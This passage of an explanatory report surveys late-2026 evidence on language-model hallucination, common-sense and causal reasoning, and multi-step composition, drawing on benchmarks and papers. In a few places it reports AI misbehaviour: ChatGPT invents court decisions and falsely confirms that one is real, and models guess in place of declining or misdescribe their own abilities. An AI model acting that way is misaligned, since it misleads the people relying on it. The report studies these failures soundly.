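which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and at t = 0.9 it is 0.9/0.1 = 9 points. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, but that is a slip, since with a penalty of 2 it would pay to answer from 67% confidence upwards.) The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
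|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model with 80% confidence in an answer should give it when the confidence target t is 0.75 and decline when t is 0.9. Some exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long had similar penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the target in the instructions, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines scores better under some penalties, and one that often guesses scores better under others. They also want the penalties added to the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on. They argue that a separate hallucination test won't change much if all the other tests still reward guessing.

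In some professions a wrong answer deserves a much larger penalty than a missing one. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it had answered yes. Many courts have since dealt with similar filings, and a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred cases by the end of 2025. In one test of AI agents on legal work, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

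### Weak points in the argument

The proofs apply only to models straight after pre-training. Products such as ChatGPT are then fine-tuned, which can upset calibration, and a large δ makes the lower limit too weak to be of much use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. The proofs therefore explain where made-up answers come from, but can't be used to predict how often a finished product will give them.

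For fine-tuning, Kalai and colleagues offer an argument about incentives. They prove that guessing is the best strategy on a test without penalties for wrong answers, and show that most tests have no such penalties. They did not run an experiment to check whether a model invents less when its developer changes the grading.

The remedy also depends on models being able to estimate their own confidence well enough to act on it. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether current models would respond properly to a stated target t, and suggest testing this by comparing the models' accuracy and error rates at different values of t.

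Finally, the scheme recognises only right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". It counts a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout. If someone asks about phones but means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be correct for the question as written but useless to them. A model can also be honest about its uncertainty without declining to answer, for example by saying "sometime in autumn" when it can't give the exact date.

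### How often models make things up in late 2026

The most informative public test is *AA-Omniscience*, from Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering, each with one short, exact answer. The models can't use a search engine and are told to answer only if confident. Another model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

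Jackson and colleagues calculate two scores besides accuracy:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ all questions without a fully correct answer

The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5 in Kalai's scheme, although the model's instructions don't state this. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A rate of 80% means that the model gives a wrong answer to four out of five such questions and a partial answer or none to the fifth.

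When Jackson and colleagues published the benchmark in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The next table shows some results from then and later, per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis published accuracy and one other score for each model. The remaining figures were calculated from those two using the formulas and are accurate to within a few points.

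| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, new questions) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |

GPT-5 knew more than twice as many answers as the small Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower net score, because it nearly always guessed when it didn't know. All these developers faced the same benchmarks, yet some of their models were far more likely than others to decline instead of guessing. This difference counts against Kalai's claim that only a change to the mainstream benchmarks can solve the problem.

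Net scores have since risen steeply. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 44, the highest score in the *AA-Omniscience* results before Artificial Analysis changed the questions. Most of the progress among the top models came from greater knowledge. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, right answers rose by 31 per 100 questions, while wrong answers fell by only 7.

The hallucination rate rose over the same period, from 49% to 73%, even though the newer model gave fewer wrong answers. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, and Fable 5.1 had only 33 such questions per 100, compared with 64 for the older model. The rate can even go up when a model makes no new mistakes. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 3 of the 9 questions it doesn't fully answer, its 12 wrong answers would be out of 18 questions instead of 21, and its rate would rise from 57%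 to 67%. Hallucination rates should therefore be reported together with accuracy.

A low rate can also be misleading. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%. It can't have known most of the answers, so it must have declined nearly all the questions.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version with 3,000 questions that leaves out those that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it in both net score and accuracy. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Less than a year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91% on the old questions, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. The change of questions can hardly account for such a large drop. Neither Gemini 4 model is among the top three for net score, where third place is 64, so each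 must get at most about two-thirds of the questions right. They know less than Fable 5.2, or at least answer fewer questions, but their answers are very rarely false.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the new model on an internal benchmark, down from 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own abilities. The 4.2% can't be compared with the figures from Artificial Analysis. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Astra's hallucination rate must have been at least 13%, because three other models had the lowest rates and the third-lowest was 13%. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more useful because both took the same test, but outsiders can't check what OpenAI's test counts as a hallucination.

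AA-Omniscience includes each question once, in one wording. A model gets full credit for a fact it can recall only in response to that question, so the scores are a poor measure of the inconsistency that Berglund and colleagues found.

### Is hallucination the price of creativity?

Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and others proving that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This result is close to the link between creativity and hallucination that Bengio and the writing group drew in 2024.

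These results are about breadth, though, which isn't quite the same as creativity. In a short story almost any plausible sentence is acceptable, so a model can be inventive without saying anything false. The trade-off matters where most plausible sentences are false, as with birthdays and court decisions. The proofs don't rule out a model that makes up a character's birthday in a story but declines to give a real person's. Whether a useful model has to hallucinate then depends on what else is lost by suppressing hallucination.

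A model that declines to answer will miss some questions it would have got right. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5 had. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 1,000 questions, that is 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed level. The two models may differ in what they know as well as in how readily they answer, but the figures give a rough idea of how many wrong answers come with each extra right one. Users who can easily check an answer may accept that trade, but a lawyer probably wouldn't. With 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 3 for a wrong one, Fable 5 would score about −1 per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 about −4. Both would do worse than a model that declined everything, unless they became more cautious when told of the penalty.

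Developers differ on whether models should guess when uncertain. Claude Opus 5 also guesses more often than its predecessor did, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, but its net score improved by 7 points. Google instead made Gemini 4 guess less often.

A model that searches for sources can answer questions it would otherwise have to decline, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. But searching takes time and money, and the model has to know enough to search well. Jackson and colleagues note that a model unfamiliar with an acronym may look for the wrong thing. They suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know little but decline readily, could suit systems that pass difficult questions on to a search tool. Search also doesn't remove the incentive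 to guess, because tests that don't penalize wrong answers still reward invented ones when the search finds nothing.

Sampling less randomly helps only when the model has learned the fact. Suppose a model gives the right date a probability of 60% and spreads the other 40% over wrong ones. With ordinary sampling it is wrong four times in ten. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable date, so it is always right. But if it never learned the date, the most probable one is a guess that it now repeats every time. The answer is still false, but it no longer varies, so the user has lost the one sign that the model was guessing. Berglund and colleagues tested models on invented celebrities at a temperature of zero, and the models still failed the reversed questions. Lowering the temperature also makes everything else the model writes less varied, including stories and brainstorming.

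## Do models understand everyday situations and causes?

The third pair from May 2024 was common sense reasoning and causality. In AI research, common sense roughly means the knowledge of objects, people and situations that nearly everyone has but few people write down, such as the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to get clean. Bengio and the writing group warned that AI researchers often define "common sense" and "reasoning" poorly and use both terms differently from how people use them when discussing human abilities. They also reported a general consensus that AI at the time fell short of human-level reasoning.

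### The car wash question

A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models got this question wrong in early 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini all recommended walking.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" when they had to answer without writing any reasoning first. Six models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of the question, with average odds between 9 to 1 and about a million to 1. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favored "drive" by 11 to 1.

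The researchers then varied the distance and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop. Distance should affect the choice for the coffee shop, since walking makes sense for 100 metres and driving for 10 kilometres, but not for the car wash, where the car has to come along however short the trip is. In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance along much the same S-shaped curve for both trips. The need for the car only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, as if it were one more reason to drive rather than a requirement that rules out walking. This is true even of GPT-OSS-120B, so its correct answers at 100 metres don't show that it applied the requirement.

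Jo tried to find out what would correct the mistake, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times in each of six conditions.

| Added to the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role for the model to play | 0% |
| Facts about the user's car, location and parking | 30% |
| An instruction to work through situation, task, action and result | 85% |
| The instruction and the facts | 95% |
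| All of these | 100% |

More context helped a little, but describing the task before recommending an action helped far more. Sonnet evidently had the information that a car wash needs a car, and used it once it had written down the user's goal. However, this remedy can fail when the prompt is long. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only the instruction to describe the task first. With the same instruction inside a long prompt of the kind that commercial products use, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one version of the prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

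### How models compare with people

SimpleBench is a broader test of everyday reasoning, with 213 six-option multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations. Some are trick questions. A model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*. The table combines scores from SimpleBench's November 2025 leaderboard with those dated 8 September 2026 in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

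| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 17.8% |
| o1-preview | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| *Average of nine people* | *83.7%* |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

Random guessing would score 16.7%, so GPT-4o did barely better than chance. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored only 10.7%, which suggests that something about the wrong options made it more likely to choose them.

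Claude Fable 5.1 scores 2.9 points above the human average, but this lead is too small to show that it is better than people at such questions. The human average comes from nine participants who answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, it has a margin of error of about five points either way from chance alone, before allowing for differences between the participants. The standard prompt also includes an instruction to pick "the most realistic answer". This hint is useful on trick questions, but ordinary users rarely give it.

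On short written questions, the best models now do about as well as an ordinary person. Many of their remaining elementary mistakes involve images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Their average dropped to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently, over repeated runs and over all four similar prompts in a group. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Only 24 of the 544 prompts are about common sense, everyday physics or causes, so the exam mainly tests other skills.

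When a question depends on a picture, it can be hard to tell whether a model lacks common sense or has misread the image. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of horses pulling ploughs and asks whether certain chains are bearing the plough's weight. The chains are taut, so the correct answer is yes. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the chains hung slack. Slack chains would carry no load, so the models may understand the mechanics and have misjudged the picture.

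### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns which things occur together. Intervention concerns what would happen if somebody acted. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if somebody had acted differently. Data from a medical study of two treatments for kidney stones show how the answers can differ between levels.

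| Patients | Successes with treatment A | Successes with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

**Association.** Patients who received B did better overall, by 83% to 78%. If you know only which treatment a patient had, you should expect a better result for one who had B.

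**Intervention.** A hospital that wants to choose one treatment for everyone needs to know what each would achieve with the same patients. A has the higher success rate for small stones and also for large ones. It looks worse overall because doctors gave it to most of the patients with large stones, who are harder to treat. To correct for this, we weight the success rate in each group by that group's share of all 700 patients, of whom 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones:

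success if everyone received A = 81/87 × 357/700 + 192/263 × 343/700 ≈ 83%

success if everyone received B = 234/270 × 357/700 + 55/80 × 343/700 ≈ 78%

The order is now reversed, and A is the better choice.

A model can do this arithmetic and still not understand the problem. The difficult step is deciding whether to adjust, which can't be done from the numbers alone. Adjusting is right here because stone size influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome, while the treatment could not change how large the stone had been beforehand. This also assumes that nothing else influenced both the choice and the outcome. If doctors had instead assigned the treatments at random, and the two groups were patients with low and high blood pressure after treatment, exactly the same numbers would make B the better choice. Any effect of the treatment on blood pressure would be part of its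 effect on patients, and adjusting would remove that part from the comparison.

**Counterfactuals.** If B failed for a patient with a large stone, would A have worked? Even if stone size is the only thing that needs adjusting for, the data give only a wide range of probabilities. Among 1,000 patients with large stones, B would fail for about 313 and A for about 270. If A fails only for people whom B also fails, it would cure 43 of the 313, or 14%. If A fails only for people whom B would have cured, it would cure all 313. The probability that A would have worked is therefore between 14% and 100%, and a model that gives a single figure has made an assumption that the table doesn't support.

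### Recalling a cause and working one out

The kidney-stone data are a standard example in statistics, so a model that recommends A may just be repeating a memorised answer. The version with blood pressure would be a better test because that answer is wrong there.

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this distinction explains much of how models such as GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 performed. They did well on causal questions that drew on common knowledge, but struggled to discover new causal relations or estimate the size of an effect. The researchers hypothesize that the models mostly reused causal statements from their training text.

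Memorisation also affects tests in which a model has to draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) checked for this by giving models part of the information about a well-known test graph or its data and asking them to fill in the rest. Models could reproduce standard test material exactly, which reasoning alone can't explain. The same check on new graphs from scientific research found no sign of memorisation, and for one of them all 16 scores were zero. These scores measure memorisation, not how well models reason about the graphs. A correct answer on the new graphs would be real evidence of reasoning, whereas on the old graphs it could come from memory.

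The strongest recent result in unfamiliar settings comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games with no instructions. Players try an action, see what changes and use that to choose the next one, so learning the rules means learning what their actions cause. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026 and needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra was better at exploring unfamiliar environments and learned how to explore them more efficiently. The baseline was originally the second-best human result on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation changed it to reflect more typical play, because a single lucky run could set the standard.

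Memorised facts about the world can't account for a score like that. But finding causes is easier for someone who can press a button and watch the result than for a doctor with the kidney-stone table, who can't go back and give the patients a different treatment. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model learns by acting, not whether it can find causes in records of what other people did or answer counterfactual questions.

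### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

Researchers explain these failures in two ways. One explanation is that models lack a causal understanding of the world and connect familiar wordings with familiar answers. The other is that models have the knowledge but don't apply it, because the wording misleads them, they lack context or they reason too little before answering. The wording of the car wash question does invite a wrong answer, because "walk or drive" implies that both are possible and the decision seems to depend on the distance.

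*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested the second view with 1,145 questions about plans that can't work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each question contains numbers that could prompt a calculation. A model succeeds if it points out the problem and doesn't proceed as if the plan made sense. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight scored below 30%. Scores fell as the number of irrelevant figures in a question increased. The models would probably score higher on a random sample of everyday questions, because Wu and colleagues selected wordings that a strong model had failed on and rewrote many of those it had passed.

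Some models mentioned the problem and helped anyway. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 did so on 44% of the questions. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked them about the underlying fact alone, without the plan and the numbers. The models answered more than 90% correctly, and the researchers conclude that the knowledge was already there. That is convincing for these cases but not very surprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem. The researchers did not repeat the test for cases in which a model had not mentioned it, which made up 31% of all questions for Opus 4.7.

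In a more informative experiment, they told two models to check first whether a plan was feasible, and both did substantially better on the whole benchmark. The instruction contained none of the missing facts, so the models must have known them already. Jo's experiment supports the same conclusion. However, an instruction to write down a verdict on feasibility before answering helped less than the more open one, and Wu and colleagues suspect that models sometimes wrote the verdict and then ignored it.

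The distance experiment in *The Model Says Walk* is the best evidence for the first view because it shows that the answers depended on the wrong fact, but those models had to answer immediately. Together, the experiments suggest that models know many everyday requirements but often fail to apply them unless something makes them think about the goal. However, Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

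The 2024 pair is therefore a poor description of the best systems of late 2026. In 2024, a model could do well on familiar causal questions but score near chance on SimpleBench. Today's best models match people on SimpleBench and can work out the rules of games they have never seen. The doubt about causes is still reasonable where a model can't experiment, as with the kidney stones, but it no longer holds in general. A more accurate pair would be everyday knowledge and the failure to use it unprompted. Telling a model to check whether a plan is feasible helps, but a user who hasn't noticed the problem has little reason to do so.

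## Can models combine many reasoning steps correctly?

Suppose a text states that Anna's mother is Beth and Beth's mother is Clara. To name Anna's grandmother, a reader has to look up Anna's mother, Beth, and then look up Beth's mother. Mathematicians call this composing functions, because the output of one step becomes the input of the next. Compositional reasoning is a looser term that also covers long multiplication, logic puzzles and proofs.

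Bengio and the writing group doubted in 2024 that transformers could, in general, combine many reasoning steps correctly. Their doubt was based on theory, so it was in effect a prediction that models would struggle as problems required more steps.

### What a single layer can't pass on

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. For every word, a head weights the other words by how well they match what the head is trained to pick out, then passes on the weighted average of their information.

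Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit on what one such layer can do. They imagine a prompt that lists the mothers of n people, then lists the mothers' jobs, and ends with a question such as "What is the profession of John's mother?" A single layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

H × (d + 1) × p < n × log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d is how many numbers each head passes on, and p is the number of bits in each number. The left side is the most information the layer can collect from the list of jobs. The right side is the information needed to write down the whole list, which has n entries with n possible jobs for each.

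The proof uses three people to show why the layer needs the whole list to find one job. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of jobs, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace and Faye may each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye knows that the question is about John, but she doesn't know who his mother is, so she has to send every job on her list. If her message is too short for that, at least two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which is right.

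Likewise, the heads in a single layer working on the word "John" can search for sentences about John but not about Helen, because the layer has not yet identified her as his mother. Each head collects d + 1 numbers from the list of jobs: d for the weighted sum and one for the total weight.

GPT-3's largest version has 96 heads per layer, and each head passes on 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the left side is 96 × 129 × 16, or about 198,000 bits. The right side becomes larger once the lists contain about 14,400 people. Peng and colleagues also prove that, for random lists and questions,

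error rate ≥ (n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p) ÷ (3n log₂ n)

With 20,000 people, a layer of this size would therefore give at least 10% wrong answers.

That result is weak in practice, because few prompts name 20,000 mothers and the proof holds only for one-layer models, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers. With two layers, the first can find Helen and the second can then search for her. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the one-layer limit to state-space models, an alternative to the transformer, so changing the design would not necessarily remove the limit.

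Peng and colleagues make a different argument for models with many layers. A transformer needs very little working memory to pass a prompt through its layers, and doubling the prompt's length adds only a fixed amount. Some problems probably need more, such as deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from one position to another. The argument depends on an unproven conjecture, L ≠ NL, which is the memory counterpart of the better-known P ≠ NP, and it applies only to problems above some unknown size. Peng and colleagues call complexity results of this kind "mere warnings".

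### What changes when a model writes out its steps

Both arguments are about a model that has to answer immediately. A model that writes a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text) can begin with "John's mother is Helen". Helen's name is then part of the text, and the heads can search for it when the model produces the next words. It is as if Xavier could go back to Faye and ask about Helen, so she would need to send him only one job.

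Writing out intermediate steps removes most of the theoretical obstacle to multi-step reasoning. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that writes enough steps can in principle solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

However, the model has to write out the steps. Peng and colleagues prove that for long chains of lookups, the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least in proportion to √(n/(Hdp)), so this minimum doubles when the lists are four times as long. The chain in their proof has about that many lookups, so the theorem mainly rules out finishing in far fewer written steps than lookups.

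These proofs are about what a transformer could do with ideal settings. They don't guarantee that training will find those settings, or that a model will carry out a thousand steps without an error. Researchers had to test that by experiment.

### The experiments of 2023 to 2025

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on three kinds of problem that they could make gradually larger: multiplication, logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. They broke each problem down into elementary operations and measured its depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before.

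ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. On the largest problems, accuracy was close to zero. To find out whether the models lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but did badly on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions that spelled out every operation had the same result. Continuing both kinds of training long after the scores had levelled off didn't help either.

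The failure with worked solutions is the most informative because written steps remove the obstacle in Peng's proof. GPT-3 had room to work out the larger products and still got them wrong, so it had not learned a procedure that carries over to longer numbers. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models match parts of a problem to similar parts seen in training. They also found that models learned shortcuts for parts of the answer. For example, a model can get the last digit of 347 × 689 right without doing the rest of the multiplication, because 7 × 9 is 63 and so the answer must end in 3.

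Primary-school word problems need far fewer steps. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Models' scores varied between versions and generally fell when the numbers changed, although the reasoning required was the same.

The researchers also added irrelevant details to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Such details lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini by about 65 percentage points, and even that of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5.

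A model that subtracts the small kiwis adds a step that doesn't belong, though it may do each calculation correctly. This is a different weakness from losing track of a long chain of steps. Children might make the same mistake, since school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, but the researchers didn't test children.

### Did reasoning models really collapse?

By 2025, developers were training models to reason at length before answering. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several of these models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

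On easy puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both fell to zero. The reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

A small, constant error rate per move can reduce scores on large puzzles to about zero, producing much the same curve as a sudden loss of ability would. The table shows the chance of a perfect solution if every move has the same chance of being right and the model never corrects a mistake.

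| Disks | Moves | 99.5% of moves right | 99.95% of moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

A model with a constant accuracy of 99.5% per move would seem to collapse between seven and ten disks. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why the reasoning in the Apple results became shorter, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The Apple researchers suspected that the model had rarely seen river crossings of that size in training.

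Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, whose first version listed the model Claude Opus as co-author. He made three objections. Models sometimes stopped because the list of moves was getting too long, and wrote this in their answers. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs of travellers across under the rules, yet the scoring counted these as failures. Finally, models did well when Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, rather than for the moves themselves.

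The objection about impossible puzzles is plainly right. The objection about length holds for 15 disks, where listing the moves at roughly ten tokens each would take more than 300,000 tokens, several times the limit of 64,000. It is weaker for ten disks, which need only about 10,000 tokens. Asking for a program also changes the task, because a program for the Tower of Hanoi takes a few lines that appear in many textbooks, while listing the moves requires keeping track of the disks throughout.

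The collapse came partly from the test and partly from the models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they left out the impossible river crossings, models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still began to fail at around eight disks, even when they were allowed to solve the puzzle in stages.

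### What long chains look like in 2026

All these results come from models that are one to several years old. Newer models do well on mathematics that needs far longer chains of reasoning than the kiwi problem.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems by expert mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 contains 43 exceptionally difficult problems, two of them public. OpenAI reports 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%.

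There are two reasons to be careful with the scores. First, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. However, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did nearly as well without such access, so access can't account for the general level of the scores. Second, 38% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven, so scores from before and after the correction aren't comparable.

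Several changes made this progress possible, and the scores don't separate their effects.

The first is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model tries a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct results more likely. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes Astra as a model trained this way. In the multiplication experiment, by contrast, GPT-3 learned to copy one fixed procedure. A model rewarded for its final answer can also learn to check its work and start again after a mistake. This matters a great deal for long chains, because the percentages in the Tower of Hanoi table apply only to a model that never corrects its mistakes.

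Models can also reason for much longer than Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens allowed. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI lets them use up to a million tokens per problem and makes them submit an answer after 660,000.

Models can now use tools for steps they used to get wrong. GPT-4 originally scored 42.5% on the MATH benchmark, but Bengio and the writing group noted in 2024 that later work had raised its score to 84.3%. In that work, the model could run code and use it to verify its answers. FrontierMath also allows models to run Python programs. A model with Python doesn't need to do long multiplication itself, so the task on which GPT-4 got 59% has lost most of its practical importance.

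FrontierMath checks only the final answer, which a model could reach through faulty reasoning. Formal proof checkers are programs that check every step of a proof, which a mathematician or a model writes in a precise language such as Lean. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark that uses this method. A model has to prove or disprove each of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A proof with one invalid step in a thousand fails, so passing the check is direct evidence that all the steps fit together. AI systems have already produced Lean-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had sought for decades.

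A model that is strong in mathematics may not be equally strong in other areas. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's combined index for mathematics but scored 164 on its software engineering index, below Fable 5.1's 167. Agents working on long tasks also face other sources of error, such as tools that fail or web pages that change.

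The formal-reasoning limitation in the 2024 pair is out of date for systems that can write out their reasoning and use tools. The theorems are still correct, but they apply to a model that has to answer without writing anything down, and people hardly ever use the best systems for mathematics that way.

### Composition without written steps

Researchers test this remaining case with two-hop questions, which require two facts in a row and which the model has to answer immediately. Models can fail on such a question even when they correctly answer both of the simpler questions it combines, a problem that Press and colleagues named the compositionality gap in 2023.

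*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises studies of models' internal processing. When a model has to name the profession of John's mother, it often identifies her internally as Helen, but its later layers then fail to use this information. One possible explanation is that the model retrieves stored facts mainly in its earlier layers. If it identifies Helen only in its middle layers, the computation has already passed the layers that could retrieve her profession.

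*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that the models could not have seen the combined answer in training. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one was a real fact from their original training. The weakness therefore depends on how the model learned the facts.

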